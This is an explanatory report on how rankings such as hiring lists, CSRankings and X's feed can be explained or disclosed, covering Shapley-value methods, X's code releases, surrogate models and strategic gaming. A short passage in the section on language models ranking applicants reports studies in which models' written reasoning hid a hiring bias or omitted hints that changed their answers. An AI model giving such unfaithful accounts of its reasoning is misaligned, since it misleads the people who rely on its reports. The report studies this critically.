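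Promises about scores can also fail, because the producer may change the formula or retrain the model. If the producer scales each factor against the whole field, as US News does, a person's score also depends on other people's figures.

### The Ranking Facts label

A producer can also give everyone on the list the same summary. Stoyanovich and Goodman proposed a label for rankings modelled on food nutrition labels, and in 2018 Ke Yang, Stoyanovich and colleagues built Ranking Facts, a tool that generates one. Its "Recipe" panel lists the factors in the formula with their weights, and its "Ingredients" panel lists the factors most strongly associated with the outcome. Other panels cover how stable the order is and how fairly and diversely the top of the list represents different groups.

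Placing Recipe beside Ingredients shows the gap between weight and influence. For the five applicants, the test would come first in the Recipe and the referral first in the Ingredients. But C might conclude from this label that the referral was to blame for third place, when it was C's main strength. *ShaRP* (Pliatsika, Fonseca and colleagues, 2025) describes this limit of explanations that cover a whole ranking, and offers a method that uses Shapley values to explain one item at a time.

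### Shapley values step by step

A *Shapley value* is the average effect of a factor on the result, over all the orders in which the factors could be added. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised these values in 1953 to divide a group's winnings among its players. In an explanation of a ranking, the factors take the place of the players and the result takes the place of the winnings.

Take C's score. The calculation begins with a stand-in, which is another applicant's complete record. It replaces the stand-in's ratings with C's one at a time and notes how much the score changes at each step. It then repeats this for every order of the three factors (there are six) and for every applicant as the stand-in, and averages the changes for each factor. In symbols, the Shapley value of factor i is

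φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other factors. Here n is the number of factors, |S| is the number of factors in S, and v(S) is the average result when the factors in S have C's ratings and the rest come from the stand-ins. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the factors in which exactly those in S come before i, and the second is the change in the average result when i is added to S.

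For a weighted sum, the order makes no difference, and each Shapley value is the weight times the distance from the average. C's test is 2.8 points below the average of 82.8, which lowers the score by 1.4 points. Experience is 5 below average and lowers it by 1.5, and the referral is 24 above and raises it by 4.8. Shapley values always add up to the difference between a person's score and the average score. Here they add up to 1.9, the difference between C's 69 and the average of 67.1.

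The order of substitution does matter when the result is a rank. With E's record as the stand-in, replacing E's experience with C's always adds 3 points. If C's test result has already been substituted, those points raise the mixed record from 54 to 57, moving it past E's 55.5 and from fifth place to fourth. If C's referral has been substituted as well, they raise it from 66 to 69, and it stays in third place.

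On average over every order and all five stand-ins, with ties counted as half a place, the test lowers C by 0.30 places, experience lowers C by 0.25 and the referral raises C by 0.55. These effects add up to zero because C is third, the average place in a list of five. The test lowered C's rank the most, although experience lowered C's score the most and both calculations use the same formula and data.

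### What ShaRP adds

ShaRP applies this calculation to four results: an item's score, its rank, whether it is in the top k (such as the applicants who get an interview), and whether it ranks above or below one other item. For the first three, it mixes the item's record with other records from the list, as in the example. For the fourth, it mixes the item's record only with that of the other item. ShaRP must be able to submit records to the ranker and read the results, but it does not need to see the formula.

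Pliatsika and colleagues tested the method on a CSRankings list of 189 departments scored on publications in four areas. Texas A&M ranked 34th. Interdisciplinary research contributed most to its score, while theory lowered the score. Systems research contributed most to its rank, raising it by 20.8 places, followed by AI with 19.5, interdisciplinary research with 18.7 and theory with 2.0. Together, the four areas lift the department about 61 places from the middle of the list.

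The explanations of score and rank differ partly because a few very high scores pull up the average. Pliatsika and colleagues report scores from 1.03 to 18.36, with a mean of 2.72. In a sample of 50 departments, every factor counted against a department's score from about 61st place down, although 61st of 189 is a good position. Every factor counted against its rank only from about 131st place down.

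They conclude that Texas A&M should concentrate on systems research to improve its rank, and on interdisciplinary research and AI to improve its score. This goes further than the method justifies. A Shapley value measures what a department's present record contributes compared with other departments' records, not what the next publication would add. A counterfactual or a simulator can show the effect of such a change. Similarly, C's referral contributes the most of the three factors, but that alone does not make it the best one to improve.

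Explaining each item's rank individually can reveal differences between items that look alike in the list. In an earlier analysis, the University of South Carolina ranked 101st and Wayne State University 102nd. AI and interdisciplinary research raised South Carolina's rank, while only AI raised Wayne State's. Comparing pairs of universities also helped explain their order. Georgia Tech ranked one place above Stanford despite lower values in AI, theory and interdisciplinary research, because its higher value in systems (7.8 against 5.4) outweighed the other three. Michigan had an even higher value in systems, 9.0, but still ranked below Stanford.

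Further tests used invented data and simple weighted sums, so the full formula was known. In one, a yes-or-no factor and a factor that varied continuously around an average each had a weight of 0.5. The yes-or-no factor decided whether an item was in the top or bottom half, and the other only set the order within each half. In another test, one factor varied more than the other and mattered more at equal weights. The less varied factor needed a weight of about 0.8 to matter about as much. When the weights were reversed, only the more varied factor mattered, although the other still had a weight of 0.2. How much each factor contributed also changed from one part of the ranking to another.

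ShaRP can also show that a learned ranker uses a factor it should not. Pliatsika and colleagues trained rankers on the sex, race and weight-lifting ability of invented applicants to a moving company. In one of these rankers, race raised applicants in much of the list by roughly 400 places out of 2,000.

The number of combinations of factors doubles with each added factor. With 10 factors and about 3,500 people, an exact explanation of one person's rank took nearly 33 minutes. Sampling 20 other people and reusing earlier results cut this to about 9 seconds, and the factors' contributions still added up almost exactly to the person's rank.

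### Do people understand these explanations?

Pliatsika and colleagues asked 13 people from their own institution 22 questions about CSRankings. Seven participants saw charts of contributions to rank, and six saw charts of contributions to score.

| Type of question | Correct with rank charts | Correct with score charts |
|---|---|---|
| Which factors explain one department's place? | 90% | 86% |
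| Why does one department rank above another? | 57% | 36% |
| What patterns run through the ranking? | 43% | 54% |
| All questions | 73% | 67% |

The group is too small to show that rank charts are better. The results do suggest that people struggle to compare two items using separate charts, and many ranked people want to compare themselves with someone who ranked higher. They may not notice their mistakes. On one comparison, nobody in the score group identified the factors that helped the higher-ranked department, yet the group's average confidence was 4.67 out of 5. Job applicants would probably find the charts harder than these participants did, who were researchers, academics and staff. Most had a background in computer science, and many already knew about explanation methods.

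*A Mathematical Theory of Ranking* (2026) proposes dividing influence over the margin between two items among the factors, in shares that are never negative and add up to one, so that opposing factors do not cancel out. For example, B leads C by 2 points on the test and 6 on experience, and C leads by 6 on the referral. Subtraction leaves B ahead by 2, which could suggest that only the test mattered. If each factor's share is proportional to the size of its difference, experience and the referral each account for three-sevenths of the influence and the test for one-seventh.

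### Explaining the whole list

Two related methods, RankingSHAP and RankSHAP, explain the order of a whole list. Both come from research on search engines, where the items are documents. *RankingSHAP* (Heuss, de Rijke and Anand, 2024) hides a factor by giving every item on the list the same substitute value, and then ranks the items again. It compares the new order with the old one using Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that keep their order minus the share that reverse it. It then uses Shapley values to divide the result among the factors.

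The five applicants show how this differs from explaining C's place. If the employer gives everyone the same test result, B and C tie and nothing else changes. If it gives everyone the same experience, C passes B. If it hides the referral, B moves to first, D ties with A, and C falls to fourth. The referral therefore affects the order most.

Heuss and colleagues built an artificial hiring system to see whether explanations could expose a bias they had planted. The system scored candidates on skills, experience and grades, and cut the score by 90 percent if a candidate did not meet the job requirements. Graduates of one university were exempt from this penalty, and graduates of another lost 30 percent of their score. When every candidate met the requirements, RankingSHAP correctly gave the requirements almost no importance. Ordinary SHAP, a widely used program that estimates Shapley values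 for one item's score, still gave them high importance because its calculation left out the other candidates. RankingSHAP was also the only one of the three methods tested to detect the bias against the second university.

On two standard sets of search data, Heuss and colleagues compared each method's ordering of the factors with a reference calculation. RankingSHAP placed the three most important factors within 0.1 places of their reference positions on one set and 0.7 on the other, while the best alternatives were off by 1.2 and 13.2. Because the reference used the same definition of importance as RankingSHAP, the test shows that RankingSHAP estimates importance well under that definition but doesn't show whether the definition is right.

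Chowdhury, Zick and Allan (2024), in *RankSHAP*, derive their method from properties they think any explanation of a ranking should have. RankSHAP measures the order with a standard score for search results, which gives more credit for relevant documents near the top. A swap between first and second place therefore matters more than one between 50th and 51st, whereas Kendall's tau, used in RankingSHAP, treats the two swaps alike.

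A user study of RankSHAP had 30 participants. Each saw ten sets of five short passages that a language model had ranked for a search query, with a bar chart meant to show which words had mattered to the ranking. The charts came at random from RankSHAP, three other methods or a generator of random values. Participants tried to put the passages in the model's order and to guess the query. The table shows how closely their order matched the model's, measured by Kendall's tau (1 is a perfect match), and how similar their guessed query was to the real one, rated by GPT-4 on a scale from 0 to 1.

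| Source of the chart | Order | Query |
|---|---|---|
| Random values | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| EXS | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| RankLIME | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| RankingSHAP | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| RankSHAP | 0.56 | 0.69 |

People with meaningless charts still did better than chance, presumably because they could guess which passages belonged together. RankSHAP's lead over RankingSHAP is about 8 percent for the order and 19 percent for the query. Chowdhury and colleagues report larger leads over the strongest competitor, of 19.1 percent and at least 30.9 percent, but the first figure matches the lead over RankLIME. The study tested whether people could predict a search engine's behaviour, not whether someone on a list could understand or contest their place.

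Pliatsika and colleagues consider both methods unsuitable for hiring or lending, where each person needs a separate explanation. This is a little too strong for RankingSHAP, because Heuss and colleagues let the user measure how one item moves instead of how the whole order changes. Even then, the method hides a factor for everybody at once, so C would learn how the list would look if the employer ignored referrals, but not what effect C's own referral had.

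### How far the methods contradict one another

Chowdhury and colleagues observe that existing explanations of rankings correlate only weakly with one another and sometimes contradict each other. Pliatsika and colleagues found the same when they compared how different methods ordered the factors for the same items. ShaRP was closest to SHAP and to LIME, which fits a simple model around one case. Other methods differed a great deal, including four versions of one method that explains an item from its neighbours in the list. The choice of method generally affected the explanation more than whether the score or the rank was being explained.

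Some of these differences are legitimate, because some methods explain C's score, others C's rank, and others the whole order. The explanation also depends on the comparison group. It is therefore hard to interpret unless its producer states which result it covers and whom it compares the person with.

Tests have not shown any one explanation method to be clearly best. In *Local Point-wise Explanations of LambdaMART* (2024), Akhavan Rahnama, Bütepage and Boström compared explanations of a common type of learned ranker. Methods designed for ranking were consistently the most faithful on one measure, but general-purpose methods often did better on three others. The producer of an explanation could therefore choose the measure that favours the one it prefers.

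Mathematical guarantees also cannot determine whether a method should explain a score, a rank or a measure of the whole order. Heuss and colleagues argue that RankingSHAP inherits the properties that make Shapley values unique, and Chowdhury and colleagues dispute this. Those properties ensure that a method divides the chosen number consistently among the factors.

Correlated factors cause a further problem. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, argue that when factors largely duplicate each other (are collinear), no ranking of them by importance can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Suppose that among past applicants, years of work and number of projects always rose together. A learned ranker could rely on either and produce the same order. After retraining, it might switch from one to the other, and an applicant whose data had not changed would get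 a different reason for the same position.

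## What can be disclosed when a trained model has no readable formula?

The employer's formula in the earlier examples had three weights, and an applicant who saw it could follow every step. Many learned rankers are neural networks, which pass a person's data through many layers of multiplications and additions. Training determines the numbers used in those multiplications, which are called the network's *parameters*. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, has billions of them. Together the parameters are the formula, and anyone with all of them, the same inputs and enough computing power could recompute a score. But nobody could read them to learn what the ranker rewards, because no single parameter stands for experience or a good referral.

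Anyone who can calculate a weighted sum can also understand how it works, but people can run a neural network without understanding it. A producer could therefore publish every number in the network and still explain very little. The social network X has come closer than most producers to publishing every number. Its "For You" feed ranks posts for each reader, and the people who write those posts depend on it for their audience.

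### The 2023 formula

On 31 March 2023, Twitter (now X) published much of the code behind its feed. A neural network estimated the probability that a reader would react to a post in each of several ways, and the post's score was a weighted sum of these probabilities.

Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists ten weights, though it wrongly says they apply to reactions a post has already received. The table applies six of them to two posts, a photo and a question, using invented probabilities that the network might predict for one reader. The posts tie on the other four reactions.

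| Predicted reaction | Weight | Photo | Points | Question | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 20% | 0.100 | 4% | 0.020 |
| Retweet | 1 | 3% | 0.030 | 0.5% | 0.005 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 1% | 0.135 | 4% | 0.540 |
| Reply that the author engages with | 75 | 0.1% | 0.075 | 1% | 0.750 |
| Negative feedback | −74 | 0.1% | −0.074 | 0.4% | −0.296 |
| Report | −369 | 0.01% | −0.037 | 0.02% | −0.074 |
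| **Total** | | | **0.229** | | **0.945** |

The question ranks well above the photo, although the reader is five times as likely to like the photo. An author can learn from the weights that Twitter valued conversation, but can't work out the probabilities the network predicted for a post. If the network had put the chance of negative feedback on the question one percentage point higher, at 1.4 percent instead of 0.4, the question would have scored 0.205 and ranked below the photo. The probabilities also differ from reader to reader, so a post has no single score or position.

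When Twitter released parts of its ranking algorithm, it withheld the trained models and the data behind them, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* He thinks Twitter could not have released them without violating users' privacy, but without them outsiders could not run the ranker to find out why a particular post did well. Twitter also withheld most of the code for training the classifiers that detect rule-breaking posts because it feared people would game them, even though platforms increasingly demote borderline posts without telling anyone.

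According to the *Engagement Weight Calculator*, even the weights were missing from the code, which had zeros as placeholders, and Twitter published the real values separately. In *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics repeated an interpretation in which a reply was worth 27 retweets, twice the figure in the table. The difference may be because Twitter changed the values shortly after the release.

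The code did reveal that Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four. Narayanan warns against reading this as two to four times the audience, because a post's reach also depends on how readers respond to it.

### The 2026 releases

X published the code for a new ranking system on 20 January 2026. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) quotes Elon Musk, X's owner, promising to repeat the release every four weeks with notes on what had changed. The accompanying guide, *X For You Feed Algorithm* by Musk's AI company xAI, describes a ranker built on a transformer, the type of neural network used in language models. X adapted the transformer from xAI's Grok-1 model.

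The new system still adds up weighted predictions but produces them differently. The 2023 network used several thousand features that engineers had chosen. In the guide's May edition, xAI reports having removed "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics", so that the transformer learns what is relevant from each reader's history of likes, replies and shares. Outsiders looking for a rule that favours some authors now have fewer rules to examine. *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (2026), from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, argues that Musk no longer needs programmers to write his worldview into the algorithm, because the model only has to learn that anger keeps people on the platform. That may be right, but outsiders cannot test it without the trained model.

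| Release | What X published | What X withheld |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Much of the code, and the weights in a separate file | Trained models, data, most safety classifiers |
| January 2026 | Code for the transformer system | Weights, trained model, data |
| May 2026 | A pipeline that outsiders can run, with a small demonstration model | Weights, full-size model, data |
| August 2026 | Weights, filters and more of the ranking code | Full-size model, data, classifier prompts, some cut-offs |

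The August release made the published code 10 to 15 times larger, according to a TechCrunch report reproduced in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. X also added an "Under the Hood" page, where people who have posted at least ten times in the past month can download a file showing whether X has put any labels on their account or posts. That file may be more useful than the code to an author whose audience has suddenly shrunk.

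Foreground Digital's *X published the real rules of reach* (2026) lists the new weights. A like was still worth 0.5 and a repost 1, but a reply had fallen from 13.5 to 5. Copying a post's link had the highest positive weight, 20, while a report had a weight of −234. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that the weights multiply predicted probabilities, and that X makes some weights large because the reactions are rare. Some readers had mistakenly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. If the network predicts a 1 in 100,000 chance that a reader will report a post, the post loses 0.00234 points, which it would regain if the chance of a like rose by about half a percentage point.

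Authors can use some of the published rules directly. After adding up the predictions, X reduces the scores of repeated posts by the same author in one batch. The first post keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5 percent and the third 43.75 percent, and no post keeps less than 25 percent. An author who knows this can space out their posts.

The weights may have mattered less than the attention they received would suggest. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, rebuilt the 2023 ranker in simplified form, with four predicted reactions, and trained it on posts about the 2024 US election. When they replaced the old weights with those of August 2026, the new order of posts had a correlation of 0.995 with the old one. They also tried 2,083 ways of dividing up the weights, and 1,489 of them gave an order with a correlation of at least 0.95. In the simulation, most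 of the order came from the predictions of the network, whose workings nobody can read. The live system makes many more predictions and may be more sensitive to the weights.

### What X still withholds

The model that X lets people download has two transformer layers and comes in an archive of about 3 gigabytes, but X itself runs a larger one. In Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Excluded to reduce gameability* (2026), the blogger Clayton Bax points out that without the full-size model nobody outside X can confirm that the published code matches the live system. TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reported that Musk had promised in July to invite outside reviewers to check whether the two match.

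Bax also examined how X detects coordinated spam in replies. A language model flags suspicious replies by following a *prompt*, a set of instructions in ordinary language. Fixed rules then confirm or reject each flag, and confirmed replies get a ranking score of zero. X published the rules but left out the prompt, to make the system harder to game. Even without the prompt, the rules show policy decisions that X had not mentioned in its announcement. The check skips threads started by accounts with fewer than 1,000 followers, and it exempts repliers with a high internal reputation score or the grey badge that X gives to government bodies and officials.

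A published number can also go out of date quickly. Peter Mick, an X user who follows the releases, reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a December 2026 thread, that the weight for "not interested" had moved in steps from −43.2 in August to −55.72. The weight of a like had also risen, from 0.5 to 0.708, so the penalty relative to a like had fallen from about 86 likes to 79, although Mick tells authors that "not interested" now hurts their posts more. Mick also found that the public code was missing a switch that decides whether posts written to attract replies lose their reply points.

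### Language models that rank applicants

An employer can prompt a language model to rank a stack of CVs against a job description. Applicants could read the prompt more easily than any formula, but they could not work out the ranking from it, because the ranking also depends on factors not stated in the prompt.

One of these is the order in which the CVs appear. In *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions* (2025), David Rozado gave 22 models pairs of CVs for 70 professions. One CV in each pair had a man's first name and the other a woman's, and each pair appeared twice, with the names swapped the second time. The models chose the candidate listed first 63.5 percent of the time, and the candidate with the woman's name 56.9 percent of the time. When they rated each CV separately, the difference in ratings between men's and women's names was negligible. Whether an employer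 has a model compare CVs or rate them separately could therefore affect who gets an interview.

The wording of a CV can also affect its ranking. Xu, Li and Jiang found in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) that models tend to favour CVs they generated. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who had used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60 percent more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who had written their own CVs. An applicant told only that the employer ranks on skills and experience would not suspect this.

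A language model can also easily give fluent reasons for its ranking, but it generates them as it does any other text, and they are not a record of the calculation. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Karvonen and Marks asked several commercial and open models to decide which applicants to interview, adding realistic details such as a company's description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent. With these details, interview rates differed by up to 12 percent between groups, favouring Black over white applicants and women over men. Models could infer an applicant's race from clues such as the college they had attended. The models' written reasoning gave no sign of the bias.

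Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar gap outside hiring, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39 percent. Both models are now old, and newer ones may do better, but an employer would need to test them to find out.

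An employer can test a model's stated reason without access to its parameters. If the stated reason for C's third place is a lack of experience, the employer can add experience to C's CV and run the ranking again. It can then restore the CV and change C's name, college or position in the prompt. If adding experience makes no difference but changing the name does, the stated reason was wrong. The employer has to run each version several times because a model's answers can vary from run to run.

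### What a producer can still disclose

A producer with an unreadable model can still describe what it built the model to do, what goes into it and how it behaves.

| Disclosure | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Objective and training labels | What the model learned to predict | X predicts likes, replies and reports; an employer's model might predict which applicants past managers interviewed |
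| Inputs used and excluded | The data that can affect a result | The CV, but not the applicant's name or photograph |
| Written instructions | The prompt, or a summary of it | "Give no credit for employment gaps or against them" |
| Human overrides | Exceptions, boosts and manual changes | X's spam check skips accounts with grey badges |
| Test results by group | Whether outcomes or errors differ | Interview rates for men and women with matched CVs |
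| Stability tests | Whether irrelevant changes alter the order | The share of applicants who change places when the CVs appear in another order |
| Log of changes | What changed and when | Each new weight, prompt or model version, with its date |

The training labels probably deserve more attention than they get. A model trained on managers' past interview decisions learns to imitate those managers, while a model trained on later job performance learns to predict that performance, even if both use the same CVs and the same code. Narayanan argues more generally that two models trained on the same data by different methods usually behave more alike than two models trained on different data by the same method. An applicant who knows that the labels came from managers' decisions can object to the ranking's values on the grounds that the managers were biased, without reading any of the model's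 parameters.

Excluding an input does not always remove its effect. The models in Karvonen and Marks's study could infer a candidate's race from the college they attended, so an employer that hides names from the model should still report results by group.

Outsiders can sometimes run such tests themselves. Gauthier, Hodler, Widmer and colleagues studied nearly 5,000 X users, some of whom switched from a chronological feed to the "For You" feed. According to Nature Asia (2026), the algorithm showed people more conservative and activist posts and demoted traditional news media, and it may have shifted users' political views. No one could have learned this by reading the code, but the result doesn't explain the position of any one newspaper.

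Stability tests help an individual applicant most directly. Five CVs can go into a prompt in 120 orders. If the employer runs 20 of these orders, chosen at random, and applicant C comes second in 8, third in 9 and fourth in 3, it can tell C that second and third place were almost equally likely. It can also rank the applicants by their average place across the runs, which makes the order of the CVs matter less.

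The law asks for some of these items already. EU rules oblige large platforms to state the main parameters of their recommender systems, for example, but by Bax's reading they do not require prompts, model parameters or source code. (A later section covers platform law.)

### Surrogate models

A producer or an outsider can also try to approximate an unreadable model with a readable one, called a *surrogate*. They collect many inputs x with the model's outputs f(x), and then fit a simple function g, such as a weighted sum or a short list of rules, that makes the total of the squared differences (f(x) − g(x))² as small as possible. A common measure of success is

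fidelity = 1 − Σ(f(x) − g(x))² / Σ(f(x) − f̄)²

where f̄ is the average output. Fidelity is 1 if the surrogate reproduces every output, and 0 if it does no better than guessing the average each time. The scoring function that Stoyanovich, Miklau and Goodman fitted to CSRankings worked in a similar way.

A surrogate model can match the original closely on average and still be badly wrong for some people. If it agrees with a lender's model on 90 percent of applications, one applicant in ten receives reasons for a decision the lender did not make.

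Li and Gao's rebuilt ranker shows that an approximation can be useful but limited. It was trained on readers' reactions instead of X's scores, so it is not strictly a surrogate, but it has the same purpose. It uses 18 features in place of several thousand. On 18,884 posts, it gave posts that linked to unreliable sources 22.1 percent of the total exposure, close to the 20.6 percent of views they received on X. But it gave the top tenth of posts 82.5 percent of the exposure, compared with 98.1 percent on X. A researcher could reasonably use it to compare groups of posts, but an author could not rely on it to explain why one post had failed.

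A surrogate can also match the outputs for the wrong reasons. Some US courts use a score called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 ProPublica, an American news organisation, fitted a statistical model to COMPAS scores. The model gave Black defendants higher scores than white defendants with similar records, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objected that COMPAS seems to depend on age in a curved way that ProPublica's model did not capture. Since the Black defendants were younger on average, the model could have attributed an effect of age to race. COMPAS's formula is secret, so neither side could settle the matter by checking it.

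A producer could exploit this freedom. *Fairwashing* (2019), by Ulrich Aïvodji and colleagues, showed that a program can search for a surrogate that closely matches an unfair model yet looks fair. A producer that offers a surrogate should therefore publish how closely it matches the model, overall and for each group, and let someone else choose the test cases.

### Should high-stakes rankers be readable?

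In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), Rudin argues that where the stakes are high, producers should use *interpretable models*, whose workings people can follow directly, instead of trying to explain unreadable ones. She argues that an explanation cannot be completely faithful to a model, because it would then be equivalent to the model and nobody would need the original.

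Her best-known example is a set of three rules for predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. The rules predict an arrest if the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. Otherwise they predict no arrest. On data from Broward County in Florida, they were about as accurate as COMPAS, which can draw on more than 130 items of information. A young man can see from the rules that his sex counts against him and can object, although being readable does not make the rules fair.

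Rudin argues that accurate, readable models often exist, because a limited set of data usually allows many different models with almost the same accuracy, and at least one of them is likely to be simple. She also argues that readable models can be more accurate in practice because people notice mistakes in them. If a clerk mistypes a defendant's number of prior offences, the COMPAS score can change without anyone noticing, but the defendant could check a model with three rules by hand.

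The usual reply is that simple models are less accurate, which also harms the people being ranked. If a complex model raised a lender's accuracy by one percentage point, the lender would make 1,000 more correct decisions among 100,000 applicants, and some of those would be loans to people the simple model had wrongly refused.

Recent evidence suggests that this cost is often small for data in tables, such as credit records. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (2025), Sven Kruschel and colleagues compared seven common machine-learning models with seven *generalised additive models* on 20 sets of data. An additive model has the form

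score = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

where each f is a curve that the producer can plot. A borrower could look up how many points a given debt costs, even if the cost rises steeply beyond a certain amount. After 68,500 runs, Kruschel and colleagues found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability.

Other results favour complex models. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Noah Hollmann and colleagues, 2025) introduced TabPFN, a transformer for tables of up to 10,000 rows. In classification tests, it did better in 2.8 seconds than a combination of the strongest earlier methods did after four hours of tuning. Nobody can read TabPFN's parameters as a formula. If such models keep improving, producers will have a stronger case for using them, though a lender cannot tell from an average over many benchmarks how much it would gain on its own applicants.

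Rudin's more modest proposal addresses this uncertainty by requiring a producer that wants to use an unreadable model to report how accurate the best readable alternative is on the same task. A lender would find it hard to defend using the unreadable model to someone refused a loan if it were only 0.2 percentage points more accurate, but might be able to if the gap were 5 points. Some producers have already chosen simpler models, including the German credit bureau SCHUFA, whose new score is described in a later section.

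The argument is weaker for CVs, posts and other free text, which a short formula cannot use directly. An employer could have a language model extract a few facts from each CV, such as years of experience and qualifications, and then rank applicants by a published weighted sum. Applicants could check these facts and tell the employer if the model got any wrong. X's feed also applies a readable weighted sum to the outputs of an unreadable model, but people who post there cannot check outputs such as the predicted probability that a stranger will reply.

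## When does keeping the rule secret prevent gaming?

X left its spam-detection prompt out of the published code to make the system harder to game, and lenders and employers often defend secrecy for the same reason. People who don't know a rule may still change their data based on a guess, although those who defend secrecy this way assume they won't. A wrong guess can lead suitable applicants to do too little or give up. Whether secrecy helps depends on what people believe about the rule, how much money or effort gaming takes, and how fast they learn.

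### Strategic classification

*Strategic classification* is the study of decision rules applied to people who can change their data in response. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) begins with the finding that students whose parents own many books do better at school. If a school used the number of books to select students, parents could buy books they never read, and the number would stop predicting how well students do.

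Hardt and colleagues describe this as a game with two moves. The producer first commits to a rule f and publishes it. For a person with data x, f(x) is 1 if the producer accepts them and −1 if it rejects them. Each person then chooses new data z to maximise

f(z) − c(x, z)

where c(x, z) is the cost of changing x into z. Moving from rejection to acceptance is worth 2, so a rejected person will game if some acceptable z costs less than 2. The producer foresees this and looks for the rule that will make the most correct decisions once everyone has responded. A decision is correct if it fits the person's original data, because gaming in this model never makes anyone more suitable.

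Such a rule can be hard to find. Hardt and colleagues have an efficient method for *separable* costs, where each set of data has its own cost and people who change their data bear only the difference. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) calls this unrealistic because it implies that, for any two sets of data, changing one into the other is free in at least one direction. In reality, an applicant with a good test result and little experience would need effort or money to look like one with a poor result and a lot of experience, and the reverse change would take effort or money too. Hardt and colleagues proved that, for general costs, finding even a nearly optimal rule is computationally intractable.

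### A cut-off of 80

Suppose a training course judges applicants by an entry score and has room for everyone who is suitable. Applicants are suitable if their honest score is 70 or more. Anyone can pay for tricks that raise their score without teaching them anything, and admission is worth enough to justify buying up to 10 extra points.

If the course publishes a cut-off of 70, applicants who score from 60 to 69 will game their way in. If it publishes a cut-off of 80, applicants who score from 70 to 79 will buy enough points to get in, while those below 70 will find that too expensive. The course then admits exactly the suitable applicants, but those from 70 to 79 must pay for places they already deserved. Researchers call this cost to suitable people the *social burden* of a rule.

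The table shows what happens if the course keeps the cut-off at 80 but hides it.

| Applicants believe the cut-off is | Who buys points | Suitable applicants who miss out |
|---|---|---|
| 80 (the truth) | 70–79, and all get in | None |
| 70 | 60–69, in vain | 70–79 |
| 79 | 69–78, in vain | 70–79 |
| 81 | 71–80, and all get in | Those at 70 |
| 90 | 80–89, needlessly | 70–79 |

Guessing the cut-off one point too low harms suitable applicants as much as guessing ten points too low, because people raise their scores only as far as they think they need to. Secrecy keeps out no additional unsuitable applicants, since a published cut-off of 80 already kept them all out.

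### The price of opacity

Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, measure this damage. In their model, people see some examples of other applicants' data and results, and use them to form a guess f̂ of the hidden rule f. The *price of opacity* is the extra error that the producer suffers as a result:

price of opacity = err(f, f̂) − err(f, f)

Here err(f, f̂) is the share of wrong decisions when the producer uses f and people respond to f̂, and err(f, f) is the share when people respond to f itself. If applicants from 70 to 79 make up 15 percent of the total and everyone guesses 70, the price of opacity is 15 percentage points.

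Ghalme and colleagues also give a condition under which secrecy is guaranteed to increase the producer's errors. It concerns the people whose result depends on whether they know the rule or guess it. In this model, all of them are accepted under an open rule and rejected under a hidden one. Secrecy therefore adds an error for each suitable person in this group and removes one for each unsuitable person. The unsuitable people are errors of the open rule, so their share of applicants cannot exceed its error rate, err(f, f). If the whole group's share is more than twice err(f, f), the suitable people must outnumber the unsuitable, and secrecy must add more errors than it removes. For example, if an open rule gets 4 percent of decisions wrong and secrecy changes the result for 10 percent of applicants, at least 6 percent of applicants are suitable people whom the producer now wrongly rejects,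 and at most 4 percent are unsuitable people whom it now rightly rejects.

The group can be large even if people's guesses are good. In the training course, guesses of 79 and 80 give different results only for applicants who end up at exactly 79, but gaming brings many people to that score.

Ghalme and colleagues estimated the effect of secrecy by simulating how borrowers would respond, using 20,222 real loan applications from the lending platform Prosper. Secrecy lowered accuracy by about 9 percentage points when each borrower had seen few examples and by about 4 points when each had seen 4,096. The simulation used Prosper's own risk scores as the correct answers, so it does not measure how many borrowers would have repaid.

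### Who can guess a hidden rule

When a rule is secret, some people can still learn more about it than others. Ghalme and colleagues used Prosper's social network to simulate borrowers who learn from the results of their friends and their friends' friends. One borrower with many contacts, some approved and some refused, guessed correctly that she would get a loan and left her data unchanged. Another would also have got a loan with her honest data, but because almost all her contacts had been refused, she misjudged the rule, changed her data and lost the loan. A third, with few contacts, could have managed the changes she needed but thought they would be too burdensome.

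When borrowers had few examples to learn from, roughly half of the creditworthy ones whom an open lender would have approved were rejected under the hidden rule. Yahav Bechavod and colleagues studied a related problem, in which people see mainly the scores of others in their own group. According to *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024), they found that unequal access to examples leads to unfair results between groups. An applicant who can pay a consultant with hundreds of past clients has a similar advantage over someone applying alone.

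### When secrecy does help

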